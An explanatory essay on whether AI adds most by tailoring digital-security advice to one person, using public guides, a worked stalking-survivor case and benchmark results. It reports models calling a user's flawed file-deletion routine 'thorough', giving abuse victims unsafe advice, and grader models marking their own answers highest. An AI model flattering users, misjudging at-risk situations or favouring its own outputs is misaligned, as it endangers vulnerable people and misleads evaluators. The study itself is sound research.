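# AI security advice tailored to one person: how it differs from public guides, and how to test for it

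## What is the claim, and what do public security guides already give?

Digital security means keeping accounts, devices, messages and personal details away from people who would misuse them. It includes technical measures, like encrypting a laptop, and *operational security*, the practice of keeping an adversary from learning one's plans, identity or location from one's own actions. Software helps little with operational security if a person keeps posting photos of the street she lives on. Governments, charities, software companies and newspapers publish advice on both, much of it free. A *public guide* is advice of this sort written for a general audience or a broad group and not adapted to the individual reader.

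People now also take their security questions to chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Unlike a web page, a chatbot lets users describe their circumstances and get an answer tailored to them, which matters a good deal for security.

### The claim and its four parts

The claim is that AI adds most by tailoring security advice to one person. On this view, an AI that combines security facts into a working plan for her provides something she probably would not have got otherwise, while reciting the same facts only gives her what a search engine would, somewhat faster.

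Suppose a woman has left a controlling husband. He set up the family's phones, his name is still on the phone contract, and he can guess the answers to most of her security questions. Like many journalists and activists, she is an *at-risk user*, someone who is more likely than most people to be attacked or is likely to be hurt more by an attack. She faces *technology-facilitated abuse*, the use of phones, accounts, trackers or home devices to monitor, control or harass a partner or former partner. Any decent guide includes advice to choose long passwords and turn on two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. But someone has to work out from facts about her which of her accounts he can still open, which changes he would notice, and what she should do first.

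That work is *tailoring*, which means choosing, ordering and adapting advice to fit one person's stated situation. It requires a *personal threat model*, an account of what she must protect, from whom, what that adversary can do, and what she can realistically do about it. If she wants to hide something, such as her new address, the result is a *concealment plan*, an ordered set of measures for keeping a person, place or activity hidden from a particular adversary.

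AI companies and the evaluators who test their models also use the term "threat model", but they mean an account of who might misuse an AI, for what and how. *Misuse scenario* is a better name for that, because the user is the source of the danger rather than the person at risk, as in a personal threat model. The same request can fit both. For example, a question about staying hidden from a former partner is a defence if an abuse survivor asks it, but can be misuse if the abuser does.

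The claim comes apart into four pieces:

1. Most of the facts of digital security are public.
2. Combining them for one case is scarce work, which few people can do for themselves or get someone else to do.
3. AI can do the combining.
4. The combining therefore accounts for most of what AI adds.

All four statements are empirical, although the last is worded as a conclusion from the others. Researchers can test the first three by collecting and counting public advice, finding out how many people manage to build a sound plan alone, and having experts grade the plans that AI produces. Even if those three are true, most of the benefit could still come from something more ordinary, such as getting a readable answer in ten seconds instead of an hour. The fourth statement is about how much of the benefit comes from each source, so researchers can establish it only by measuring those shares.

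*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI than without it. The *baseline* is the help she would have had anyway, such as web search or public guides. Call her result B with the baseline, G with an AI given only her general question, and T with an AI also given her situation. Uplift is T − B. The *tailoring gain*, T − G, is the part of uplift that appears only when the AI is given her situation. The claim holds for her if the tailoring gain is more than half of the uplift.

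Suppose experts grade security plans out of 100, and B, G and T are 40, 50 and 75. Uplift is 35 points and tailoring gain is 25, so the claim looks right. If G were 65 instead, uplift would still be 35 points, but tailoring gain would be only 10 and the claim would be wrong. A test that compares only "with AI" and "without AI" would give the same result in both cases.

The fair comparison for an AI's plan is the plan the reader would have made from a public guide, not the guide alone. The woman with the shared phone contract already knows her own situation and may adapt the guide's advice to it. For some readers, the resulting plan would be pretty good.

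### What the guides contain

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American non-profit that campaigns for digital privacy and free speech, publishes *Surveillance Self-Defense*, one of the best-known public guides. Its front page offers explanations of how online surveillance works, instructions for installing particular tools, further reading, and a guided tour of common security scenarios. The guide covers adversaries "from petty criminals to nation states", according to EFF's *Basics*. EFF suggests that newcomers begin with the planning guide.

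EFF's *Your Security Plan* teaches a method in which readers ask themselves six questions: what they want to protect, whom they want to protect it from, how bad it would be to fail, how likely they are to need the protection, how much trouble they will go to, and who their allies are. EFF calls the things worth protecting *assets*, which in digital life are mostly information such as emails, contact lists and location. An *adversary* is any person or body that threatens an asset, such as a boss, a former partner or a government. *Risk* is the likelihood that a particular threat to a particular asset will happen. EFF distinguishes risk from capability. For example, a mobile phone company can look at a customer's data but is very unlikely to post them online to embarrass her.

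These are good questions, and they are a fair description of a personal threat model. EFF's short handout, *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)* (2025), uses that term for the exercise. It has the same six questions and asks readers to write down their answers at nearly every step, including which data they keep and where, who might want them, which threats they will take seriously, and which are too rare or too hard to fight. For the question about what protection would require of them, it asks readers to note their financial, technical and social constraints.

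EFF can't answer its six questions for the reader. It tells readers that there is "no definitive answer" and that they have to judge from what they value and what is likely to happen. In its examples, a lawyer on a national security case will put up with much more inconvenience than someone who emails cat videos to the family. Most readers are somewhere between those two and have to place themselves. Once the reader has written down her six answers, the handout tells her that she can start deciding which tools to use, and sends her to the website. Turning those answers into a list of measures in the right order is most of the work of making a plan, and EFF leaves nearly all of it to her.

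Guides for a single profession are narrower. The *Digital Safety Kit* (2019) from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), last reviewed in October 2024, covers personal data online, accounts, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software), devices, encrypted communication, safer browsing and border crossings. Many of its more than eighty bullet points are concrete enough to act on at once, such as printing out backup codes or setting a calendar reminder to look oneself up online. CPJ calls the kit a "general starting point" and refers people to its safety notes for more. CPJ's shorter *Digital Safety Checklist* (2026) gives every journalist the same list of device settings to switch on.

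CPJ has a form for fitting security advice to the person, the *Digital Security Risk Assessment Template* (2023). Its first part begins, "Everyone has a different digital safety risk profile", followed by a column of questions beside a column of empty boxes. One part covers the journalist's everyday habits, and the other covers a particular story. The questions include whether she has researched the technical capacity of the people she is investigating, whether someone could make a legal request for her data, and whether she is at risk of arrest. CPJ wants her to discuss the form with editors, colleagues or family, and to give them copies. The questions are much closer to her life than a generic checklist is, but she has to supply the answers.

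### What the reader has to work out

To know which threats apply to her, the journalist must find out what her adversaries can do. CPJ's advice in the kit is a single line telling her to research their "tech capabilities". If she is investigating a police force or a large company, that could take weeks and produce no clear result. CPJ also tells readers to check whether encryption is legal in the country they live in or are travelling to, but does not say where it is legal.

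Another difficulty is that eighty bullet points under seven headings are not in order of priority, and a reporter with one free evening before a trip needs to know which three to do.

Some of the measures also conflict. Suppose a freelancer has to cross a border next week, and her only laptop holds interviews with a source who could lose his job. CPJ recommends traveling with a clean device if she can afford one. If she can't, it suggests backing everything up to an external drive or the cloud and wiping the laptop, but it also warns that files in the cloud may not be encrypted. Encrypting the laptop protects the interviews from a thief, but does much less against an official who can make her unlock it. A VPN, which routes her internet traffic through another company's servers, hides her browsing from her internet provider, but the provider can still see that she is using a VPN, which is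 itself a problem in some countries.

All of those statements are sound, but which should take priority depends on things CPJ doesn't know: the law at her destination, her bank balance, and whether she worries more about the border or the source's employer.

A better guide could settle these things in advance, but only up to a point. Even if each of EFF's six questions had just four possible answers, a guide with a separate page for every combination would need 4,096 pages. Publishers compromise by writing for groups, such as journalists, or occasions, such as a protest, so the realistic contrast is between advice fitted to a group and advice fitted to a person. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), which scored the security advice of 18 LLMs on 450 test questions, says that guides are "by necessity distilled" into prioritised lists for general audiences or specific groups,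 whereas LLMs could become a source of bespoke advice. The paper makes this point in its discussion but did not measure it, and its tests found enough bad answers that the point should be read only as a possibility.

Human experts can tailor security advice to one person, and some at-risk users get such help. But CPJ (2019) warns that dedicated training "may be expensive or inaccessible", and points journalists to the "wealth of information online" instead. This covers the first two parts of the claim, that facts are plentiful and help in applying them is scarce. CPJ works with journalists all the time, so its judgement is some evidence, but it is not a count of trainers or of people who went without training.

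### Too much advice: the count from before chatbots

For the abundance of facts there is a proper count, although by now it is history. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, gathered their pages in September 2017 and ran their surveys in 2019, years before anyone could ask ChatGPT. They had 50 people write search queries about digital security, took the top twenty Google results for each of the 110 usable queries, and added pages from sites that security researchers, university IT staff and librarians recommended. After throwing out irrelevant pages, advertisements and articles without any usable advice, they had 614 documents. Two of the researchers went through these by hand and marked 2,780 pieces of advice, which boiled down to 374 distinct recommendations. (A total of 400 also appears in the paper.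 It includes 26 recommendations from earlier research that none of the collected pages contained.)

Redmiles and colleagues then asked security professionals and members of the public to judge the recommendations. The 41 professionals considered 89% of them effective, but placed 118 different ones among the top five things a user should do. The 1,586 members of the public did no better, placing 146 among their top three, and their priorities had little or no relation to those of the professionals. The researchers called this a "crisis of advice prioritization".

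The figure of 118 probably makes the experts look more confused than they were. Three experts rated each recommendation, and a typical expert saw only about 38 of the 374, out of context. People who judge a few items at a time will give out too many top ranks, and Redmiles and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result. But it doesn't explain why the experts who rated the advice to change a password only if it has been compromised called that advice harmful, when the American standards body NIST had by then adopted it.

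The average document in the study contained between four and five recommendations, a manageable list for a person who opened one page and followed it. The advice became overwhelming when she opened several, so her problem was choosing which page to follow.

This strongly supports the statement that the facts are public. Its support for the statement that combining is scarce is weaker than it first appears, because Redmiles and colleagues did not ask for tailoring. They wanted security experts to measure which habits reduce harm and cut the advice down to the smallest set that does the most good. That list would be the same for everybody, and an AI could recite it without knowing anything about the user, so it would raise G but not the tailoring gain. They do add that the measurements should show what works for which users and in which threat scenarios, which would begin to split the single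 list into many.

Readability also makes it harder to tell whether an AI's advice helps because it is tailored. Redmiles and colleagues tested how well ordinary people understood the pages by asking them to fill in words missing from passages. Pages from EFF and from groups sponsored by Tactical Tech, another non-profit, made up about a fifth of the collection, and their average score fell in the low comprehension range. An AI that only put EFF's guide into plainer English would give many people real uplift without any tailoring.

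### What people ask when the guides run out

More recently, Thomas, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit*, used an LLM to sift Reddit posts from 2021 to 2025 and found about four million that asked for help with digital privacy, safety or security. One was from a player whose game account had an intruder. He had changed the password, logged every other device out and set up two-factor authentication, as a guide would have told him to do, but the intruder was still getting in. Thomas and colleagues suggest that he may have had malicious software on his computer, a guess that depends entirely on knowing which steps he had already tried.

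They conclude that one-size-fits-all advice is brittle, and the posts they quote support this. But people who find their answer in a guide have no reason to write to Reddit, so the collection can't show how often the guides are enough. Most of the researchers also work at Google, which makes LLMs, and they present AI agents as a promising remedy. The posts also complicate the idea of a plan. In the 250 that the researchers read closely, 66% of people wanted to understand what was going on, while 40% wanted to know what to do (a post could count as both). Explaining a strange login to the person who saw it is a sort of tailoring, but it isn't yet a plan.

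Real chatbot conversations fit the claim less well. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified 14,727 security and privacy prompts in a large collection of real conversations. In a sample of 450, a third asked for general knowledge, which people might equally look up with a search engine, and only 11.8% asked for a protective assessment or countermeasures. The sample took equal numbers from nine topics, so these are not the shares among all users. The researchers also checked 100 conversations and found that just 10 of the 171 security prompts in them depended on earlier messages, so people don't seem to have been building plans step by step with an AI.

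This could mean that AI security help is useful mostly for quick facts. Or people may not yet have learned to tell a chatbot about their situation, and so miss the advice that would help them most. We can't tell which from the prompts alone, because they record what users asked for but not what would have improved their security.

### A manual or a coach

Researchers who study terrorism are having the same argument. For *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), the German broadcaster DW spoke to Adam Hadley, director of the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism, which runs the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a test of how models respond to extremist requests. Hadley grants that "a determined person will eventually find most information", but he thinks the models change how quickly, easily and completely someone gets it. He finds the conversation itself far more worrying,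 because he argues that having a coach is very different from coming across a bomb-making manual.

Yuri Neves, research manager at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, raised the doubt in the same article. He said many discussions have focused on whether an AI gives people information they could not have got in some other way, and whether that makes a difference in kind. He takes the danger seriously, and his *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (2026) describes violent extremists of several kinds using AI for propaganda, translation and attack planning. His question is what AI adds to these activities.

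The two men disagree less than they seem to. Hadley would mostly agree that a person could have found the information anyway, but he thinks this is the wrong test. He has a point, because a driving instructor is useful even though the rules of the road are sold in every bookshop. A test that counts only new information would give a score of zero to even an excellent coach who works entirely from public facts.

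But tailoring, or fitting the training to the trainee, is only one of the things a coach does. A coach also looks things up quickly, explains them, answers follow-up questions and keeps the trainee's spirits up. Hadley first mentions speed and ease, which also separate a good search engine from a bad one. So he could be right that conversational AI is more dangerous than a manual even if the claim about tailoring is false.

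Whether a plan made entirely of public facts counts as uplift depends on the definition. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on the benchmark, defines uplift as the difference between what someone could "assemble from ordinary public sources" and what the model provides, and it counts reaching an outcome faster or more reliably. That definition is broad enough to include such a plan. It also makes uplift depend on the person, since a practised planner could have assembled the plan without the model but a confused teenager could not.

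Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, is closer to Hadley's view. He argues that capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, because anyone can want to do harm, but planning and carrying out an attack takes specialised knowledge. This supports the idea that something is scarce, but Klempner treats knowledge and planning together, and the claim about tailoring requires separating them. If would-be attackers lack a technical fact that is hard to find, Neves's question about information is the right one. If they have the facts but can't put them together, the question will miss most of what an AI does for them. It would miss the same kind of help in the case of the woman with the shared phone contract, who could have looked up every fact she needed.

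## How does an AI turn general security advice into a plan for one person?

People were turning general security advice into individual plans before chatbots existed. *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (Havron, Freed and colleagues, 2019) describes a New York service in which trained technologists meet with abuse survivors. The consultant asks what is worrying the client, finds out which devices and accounts she has and who else can access them, inspects them, and then advises her and the caseworker who referred her. For 23 of the first 44 clients, the consultants found possible spyware, a compromised account, or settings that an abuser could exploit.

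An AI has to do similar work with less information. A chatbot can use only what the user has typed or uploaded, and perhaps some notes saved from earlier conversations.

Turning general security advice into a plan for one person takes eight steps: asking about the person's situation, inferring what the adversary can do, noting the person's constraints, choosing measures, resolving conflicts between them, putting them in order, preparing for failure, and revising the plan when the person reports back.

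### A stalking case and eight public tips

Suppose Helen has moved to another town with her nine-year-old son to get away from a former partner who stalks her. She works at a college that lists its staff online. The cloud account she and her former partner shared for photos and files when they lived together still exists. She has applied for a protection order, and the court hearing is in six weeks.

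The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American charity, publishes a *Technology Safety Plan* for survivors and their advocates. Eight of its tips are familiar from security guides: change passwords, check devices and their settings, get a new device, turn off location sharing, protect your address, give out less personal information, document what happens, and report it. NNEDV also warns that an abuser may react badly to some of these steps, so even the facts that complicate Helen's case are public.

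### Finding out about her and about him

Helen's first message to a chatbot probably won't contain most of this. She may write only that her ex is stalking her and she doesn't want him to find her new home. A search engine would only return pages that match that sentence. To tailor a plan to her, someone has to ask her questions, and the useful ones are those whose answers would change the plan.

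Havron and colleagues wrote a questionnaire for this purpose and showed it to social workers, police and lawyers. Many of them said it should cover children's devices, including whether children take them on visits to the other parent. The researchers added five questions about this, and later saw several clients who were probably being monitored through their children's devices. BCSTH, an association of women's shelters in British Columbia, has a separate planning tool for this kind of monitoring.

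The question about visits doesn't apply to Helen, because her ex is not her son's father. But when the chatbot asks who set up the boy's tablet, it turns out that the tablet is still signed in to the shared cloud account. She had never thought of it as a security problem.

The same question could have been on a printed form, but a form can't follow up on a surprising answer. NNEDV gives advocates a list of such questions in *Assessing for Technology Abuse and Privacy Concerns*, and warns that the list is only a quick assessment and not exhaustive.

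Asking Helen questions carries its own risk. EFF points out that people may need to destroy a list of their adversaries once they finish planning, and a long conversation about a stalker contains the same kind of information. If Helen logs in to the chatbot with an old email account that her stalker can open, he can read the conversation. The AI should therefore first find out which device and login she is using.

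The next step is to work out what the stalker can do. A stalker who used to live with his target may have no technical skill and still know her passwords, her habits and her mother's maiden name. NNEDV suggests working backwards from what he seems to know. If he knows where she is only when she drives, the source may be in the car. If he knows everywhere she goes, it may be something she carries.

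Suppose he texted Helen last month about her son's new bike, which the boy had photographed on his tablet. That suggests he is reading the cloud account. If so, he may already have her address, since a photo file can record where it was taken. But a relative may have shown him the picture, so a careful answer would present the inference as a guess and suggest how to check it.

The right measures also depend on how far along she is in leaving him. *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users* (Matthews, Bursztein and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than nine years of work at Google, including interviews with survivors. It reports that two-factor authentication may not keep out an abuser who physically controls the survivor, but may be one of the best steps for a survivor living apart from him. Survivors who had escaped were careful to hide even their employer's name, and Helen's is on a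 public web page.

The plan also has to fit Helen's constraints. The college wants students to be able to reach her, she can't afford to move again, and she has one free evening this week. Her court case adds another constraint, because documenting evidence means keeping it unaltered, as WomensLaw's *What does it mean to document my evidence?* explains to survivors. EFF's guide includes a question about constraints, but it can't show Helen which measures hers rule out.

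Matthews and colleagues list ten factors that raise a person's risk, including a relationship with the attacker, prominence, and too little money or time. They note that combinations of these factors can create new risks. A guide for one group usually focuses on the factors that define that group, but Helen has an abusive ex, a public-facing job and very little time, all at once.

### Choosing measures that fit together

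With those answers, the eight tips look rather different.

| Public tip | What becomes of it in Helen's case |
|---|---|
| Get a new device | Drops out. She bought her phone after she left, and he has never handled it. |
| Report what happens | Mostly drops out, because the police and the court already know. Before she reports a post to a website, she saves a copy. |
| Give out less personal information | Shrinks to one urgent job, the college staff page. |
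| Protect your address | Stays, and now includes the school and any court papers that go to him. |
| Check devices and settings | Starts with the tablet. She looks and takes notes, but deletes nothing yet. |
| Document what happens | Comes before any change to the shared account. |
| Change passwords | Fine today for her bank and new email, but the shared account has to wait. |
| Turn off location sharing | Protects her address, but he may notice. |

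With a search engine, she has to do nearly all of this selection herself, and often work out the instructions too. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) put questions from a stalking forum to Google and several chatbots. Only 11% of the relevant web pages mostly gave steps that a person could follow, compared with 46–88% of all answers, relevant or not, from three general-purpose chatbots. But clear steps may still be wrong for her situation. An AI could turn "change your password" into perfect instructions for the shared account and make things worse.

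The shared account is the hardest part of Helen's plan. If she closes it today, he will probably notice, and NNEDV warns that some abusers become more dangerous when they feel they have lost access. She may also destroy files she needs in court. But if she leaves it open, he can keep reading it, and he may delete the evidence himself, a danger that WomensLaw's *Why is documenting evidence important in cases involving technology abuse?* raises. A model can easily miss this sort of conflict. When Meiklejohn and colleagues tested models on a spyware question, most explained how to remove the spyware without mentioning that sudden removal could set off violence.

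Some conflicting needs can both be met. Helen wants to block her ex's emails, but the court may need them. WomensLaw suggests an email rule that sends them straight to a separate folder, where she can keep them without having to look at them.

Other conflicts appear only when somebody compares a tip with Helen's circumstances. For people whose phones aren't safe, WomensLaw's *How should I document technology abuse?* suggests storing evidence in a cloud account, which is sensible unless the abuser can open that account. NNEDV suggests that a survivor might keep her old phone so that the abuser thinks she still uses it. This could be a good idea for someone still living at the old address, but in Helen's new flat, an old phone signed in to the shared account could show him where she lives.

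An expert could mark each of Helen's eight tips correct on its own, but whether a measure is right for her plan also depends on the other measures, what she has already done and what he can see. "Save the evidence" and "close the old account" are both good advice, but closing the account first could lose her the case. So a model can get every relevant fact right and still produce a bad plan, and checking the facts one at a time won't reveal that.

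### Order, failure and revision

Eight measures can be done in 40,320 orders, and most of the differences don't matter, but a few matter a great deal. Tabassum and colleagues recommend separating low-risk steps from those that are irreversible or that an abuser could observe, and thinking about evidence and safety before taking the riskier ones. NNEDV gives similar warnings with individual tips but doesn't turn them into a timetable. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the query, not by what the person should do first.

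For Helen, the plan could start with switching off the tablet. That stops it sending photos and its location to the shared account, he may think the battery is flat, and she can undo it. Then she needs to copy the evidence to a new account that only she can open, but a login from an unfamiliar device may send him an alert. Support workers can help survivors decide when and how to collect evidence "without tipping off the abuser", according to BCSTH's *Safely Preserving Digital Evidence of Technology Facilitated Violence* (2025), so she should talk to one before copying anything.

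In the same week, she can ask the college to replace her staff entry with a general department contact, tell the school who may collect her son, and ask her lawyer whether the court papers show her address. None of these steps sends him an alert. She changes the shared account's password only after the copies are safe and she and her advocate have planned for how he may react. Closing the account can wait until her lawyer says the court no longer needs it.

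The plan also has to cover what happens if part of it fails. Matthews and colleagues describe four states that users pass through, in no fixed order: prevention, monitoring, an active event, and recovery. People in an active event may be too stressed or panicked to think rationally. So it makes sense for Helen to write down, while she is fairly calm, whom she will call if he appears at the school and where she and her son could stay if he has found the flat, which the bike photo means he may already have done. She can get a hotline number from a guide, but not an assessment of which of her own measures is most likely to fail.

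Finally, the plan has to change as things happen. EFF tells readers to set a calendar date for reviewing their plan, which is good advice, but a stalker may do something new before then. Suppose Helen comes back after two weeks and says that her ex has mentioned her son's sports day. The tablet has been off since before the event, so it is unlikely to be the source, and the school newsletter or another parent is more likely. An AI that still has the earlier conversation can move the school to the top of the plan and keep the rest. With a search engine, she would have to start again. Few people seem to use chatbots this way so far, judging by the conversations that Kim and colleagues checked.

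### When one weak measure sinks the plan

Fitting each measure to the person matters most when one failed measure would defeat the whole plan. Hiding an address from a stalker is an example, because a single leak is enough to reveal it.

Suppose Helen's plan has eight measures, all of which have to work. Call a measure sound if it works in her situation, and suppose that each is sound with probability 0.90, independently of the others. The probability that the whole plan holds is

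0.90⁸ ≈ 0.43

If better fit raises each measure to 0.98, the plan holds with probability

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

In these illustrative numbers, which don't come from any study, a small improvement in each measure nearly doubles the chance that the plan works. But raising all eight measures from 0.90 to 0.98 means cutting each one's failures from one in ten to one in fifty. If the AI improves only one measure, the plan's chance of working rises from 0.43 to 0.47, which is too small a change for Helen to notice.

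The result also changes a lot when measures overlap. Suppose the eight measures form four pairs, and either measure in a pair is enough. A pair fails only if both measures fail, with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the plan holds with probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. The individual measures are no better than before, yet Helen is safer than she would be with eight well-fitted measures and no backups. Evidence is easy to protect this way, since one surviving copy is enough. An address is harder to protect, because a second lock on the cloud account doesn't stop someone from finding it through the staff page.

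Failures may be correlated too. If all eight measures work or fail together, the plan holds with probability 0.90. If no two ever fail together, their eight 0.10 chances of failure add up to 0.80, and the plan holds with probability only 0.20. So correlation helps a plan that needs everything to work, but it makes backups less useful. If Helen sets up two warnings about strange logins and both go to an inbox that her ex can read, they are at best as useful as one. If both measures in each of the four pairs always fail together, the probability that the plan holds drops from 0.96 to 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66.

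A single misunderstanding about her situation can make several measures fail together. If the AI wrongly assumes that he can't open the shared account, every measure that relies on that assumption fails. Asking one good question at the start could then protect her more than careful work on all eight measures.

### How much of this needs an AI?

A careful reader could do everything above with free material. EFF supplies the questions, and NNEDV warns readers to document evidence before they cut off an abuser's access. Someone who works through both may end up with much the same plan as Helen's. In that case, the earlier scores B and T would be close for Helen, and the AI would mostly have saved her time and caught a few things she forgot.

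Even reminding Helen of what she forgot may not require AI. Havron and colleagues asked every client the same questions about children's devices, so a paper form could have led her to the tablet. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, publishes a similar form for children, but the guide to it, *My Tech Safety Plan*, warns that deciding on the most appropriate answers is "not necessarily a simple process". Some of what looks like tailoring therefore comes from a good questionnaire, so a fair baseline for testing AI advice would include one.

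Still, time matters to someone with a hearing in six weeks, and how capable a reader someone is depends partly on their circumstances. Helen might make an excellent plan on a quiet Sunday but be unable to make one on the night he texts about the bike. If the advice is sound, the argument for using AI is much stronger on that night.

More basically, a model that never asks about the person's situation can't tailor its advice. If Helen types her one sentence and gets eight tips back, she has received G, however well written the tips are. Meiklejohn and colleagues chose questions that a model could answer in one turn, and left for future work the question of when a model should ask for more context first.

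Asking questions also has limits. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) points out that even human clinics depend on what clients report, which may be incomplete because of distress, poor recall or fear for their safety. Havron and colleagues partly addressed this problem by inspecting the devices, and they say their consultations would have been much less effective without the tools they built to do so. A chatbot that knows only what Helen tells it could learn about the tablet by asking, but it would miss spyware she doesn't know about.

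The worst case is a fluent plan with an error Helen can't see. Tabassum and colleagues warn that chatbots' fluency can make unsafe recommendations look authoritative, and tailoring probably adds to this. A plan that mentions her son, the college and the date of the hearing feels as if somebody has thought about her case. She can check those details, but she can't easily check whether the cloud service will alert her ex when she downloads the files, and her safety may depend on that.

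In the New York clinic, the consultant passes the findings to a caseworker who knows the client's history and can judge whether it is safe to act on them. A chatbot user may have no such person. An AI could partly make up for this by stating the assumption behind each step, such as "he can't open your new email account". Helen could then correct the assumptions about her ex, whom she knows better than any expert does, and check the technical ones with an advocate or on the cloud company's help pages before she acts.

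## How well do current models fit security advice to the person asking?

Current models answer most everyday security questions well. They are worse at noticing when standard advice doesn't suit the person asking, which can be dangerous for someone who lives with an abuser. It is hard to say how often they miss this, because nearly all the tests use single questions with little personal detail.

### Averages on everyday questions

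The broadest test is HelpBench, from June 2026. Meiklejohn and colleagues chose 450 questions from 2021 to 2024 Reddit posts asking for help, with 50 on each of nine topics, including hacked accounts, scams, privacy tools and harassment. One person wanted to know whether someone with access to their AirPods could track them. To protect the people who posted, the researchers had an LLM reword every question as a message to a chatbot, then corrected the wording by hand.

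Each of 18 models answered every question five times, which produced 40,500 answers with an average score of 82%. GPT 5.0 did best with 87%, and Qwen 3 did worst with about 67%. Qwen's next version scored much higher, but in the other families newer versions scored within three points of older ones, and some scored lower.

Some answers were much worse than this average, with 14% scoring below 65% (the abstract rounds this to "one in ten"). The share of answers below 65% ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3. On 7% of the questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%.

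### What the score measures

Experts wrote a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each question. Each criterion is worth one, two, three or five points. An answer earns points for including something useful or for avoiding a particular mistake. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

One question is about Tor, a network that hides which websites a person visits. Some governments block Tor, so volunteers run unlisted entrances called bridges. The user asks how a bridge can conceal that he is using Tor, when a government could look up bridges as easily as he can. The rubric has five factual criteria:

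| Points | An answer earns them if it |
|---|---|
| 5 | says that a full list of bridges is slow or difficult to get |
| 5 | explains that bridges can disguise Tor traffic as something else |
| 3 | confirms that governments can find and block bridges |
| 3 | doesn't claim that governments can easily block all of them |
| 5 | doesn't claim that bridges fail to conceal the use of Tor |

An answer that explains the disguise and says that blocking happens, but leaves out the difficulty of listing bridges, earns 16 of the 21 points, or 76%. An answer on an unrelated topic would earn 8 points, or 38%, just for avoiding both mistakes. Every rubric also has criteria for delivery, such as putting the most important information first and giving no more steps than the question needs.

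An answer that fails the user can therefore still get a middling score. Meiklejohn and colleagues work through one answer to a user who has a complicated routine for destroying sensitive files and asks whether he needs it. The routine is flawed because moving a file into an encrypted folder can leave a recoverable copy behind. The model missed this and called his method "thorough". The answer still scored 56%. More than half of its points were for avoiding mistakes, and three were for putting the most important information first, although that information was wrong.

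Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers for the main results. On answers that the experts had also graded, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.96 for facts but only 0.78 for delivery, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its grades are therefore more reliable on whether an answer is correct than on whether it suits a worried reader.

### Real prompts, newer models and changing answers

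The questions people actually type to chatbots are more mixed. Kim and colleagues, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, studied a sample of 450 real prompts. In a third of them, people asked for general knowledge. In another 20.9%, they wanted help with a practical problem, often an account ban. In 13.8%, they wanted the model to produce something for a security task, and in 10.2% they asked about the model itself, including what it does with their data.

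The researchers then picked 270 prompts from their full collection that asked for advice, and sent each one ten times to each of five models. They graded the answers against checklists, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 7 or more is good. They also used a program to check whether the key sentences in one answer supported those in the model's other answers to the same prompt.

| Model | Average quality | Prompts averaging 7 or more | Prompts answered consistently |
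|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

The three commercial models that scored highest were also the graders. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest marks, so Kim and colleagues averaged the marks from all three. Averaging reduces this bias, but Qwen 3 and Llama 4 were not graders and so could not benefit from it. The commercial models could also search the web. The gap between GPT 5.5 and Llama 4 is probably too large for either advantage to explain.

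Llama 4 gave the worst advice and was the most consistent, so consistency doesn't show that advice is good. It also doesn't show that advice fits the person asking, since a model that gave everyone the same advice would be perfectly consistent.

Good answers also varied from one run to the next. Users asked whether HTTPS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, makes a website safe. Claude 4.7 said in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain name, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or more. This contradiction is unlikely to hurt anyone, because both correctly warned that a site with a padlock can still be a scam. A contradiction would matter much more if a chatbot told Helen on Monday to copy her evidence before closing the shared account, and on Friday to close the account first. The checklists would be little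 help in detecting that, because they mostly cover what an answer should include.

### Questions that mention what the user has tried

HelpBench comes closest to testing tailoring in the questions that mention a step the user has already taken, such as running an antivirus scan. A good answer should take that step into account. For each of the 18 models, the average score on these questions differed by only 0 to 3 points from the average on the other questions, and the difference was statistically significant for just five models.

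One example suggests that models may not be good at using this sort of detail. A user locked out of an account on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, mentioned spending half an hour making four new ones. This was probably making things worse, because platforms often treat multiple accounts as suspicious, but most of the answers didn't mention it.

If only one criterion depends on what the user has done, and it is worth 5 of 43 points, a model that ignores the user's history can still score 88%. The rubrics deduct points for actions that are redundant in context, but an answer can lose the same points for giving too many steps, so the score doesn't show which fault it had.

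The comparison also uses different questions for each group, and those that mention earlier steps may be easier or harder than those that don't. Measuring how much tailoring helps would require asking the same question with and without the user's situation. Google's *Help-seeking and help-giving*, the public release of HelpBench, includes the questions, the rubrics and a label for questions that mention earlier steps. Anyone could delete those steps, ask again and compare the scores, including for newer models, for which Google lists no results.

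### Sound advice in the wrong situation

Meiklejohn and colleagues found the most critical failures in at-risk contexts. When a user asked how to hide her location from an abuser, one model suggested going to a shop in disguise because "abusers rarely go to stores midday." In a stalking case, models dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation. Yet the harassment questions, which include stalking and abuse by partners, averaged 82%, the same as the whole benchmark, so the averages alone don't show a particular problem there.

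Models also gave some impractical advice. One told a user who suspected malware that the safest course was to get rid of the device. Another told someone who wanted stricter privacy settings on payment apps to open an account at a different bank. Both suggestions might work, but most people would want to try something less drastic first.

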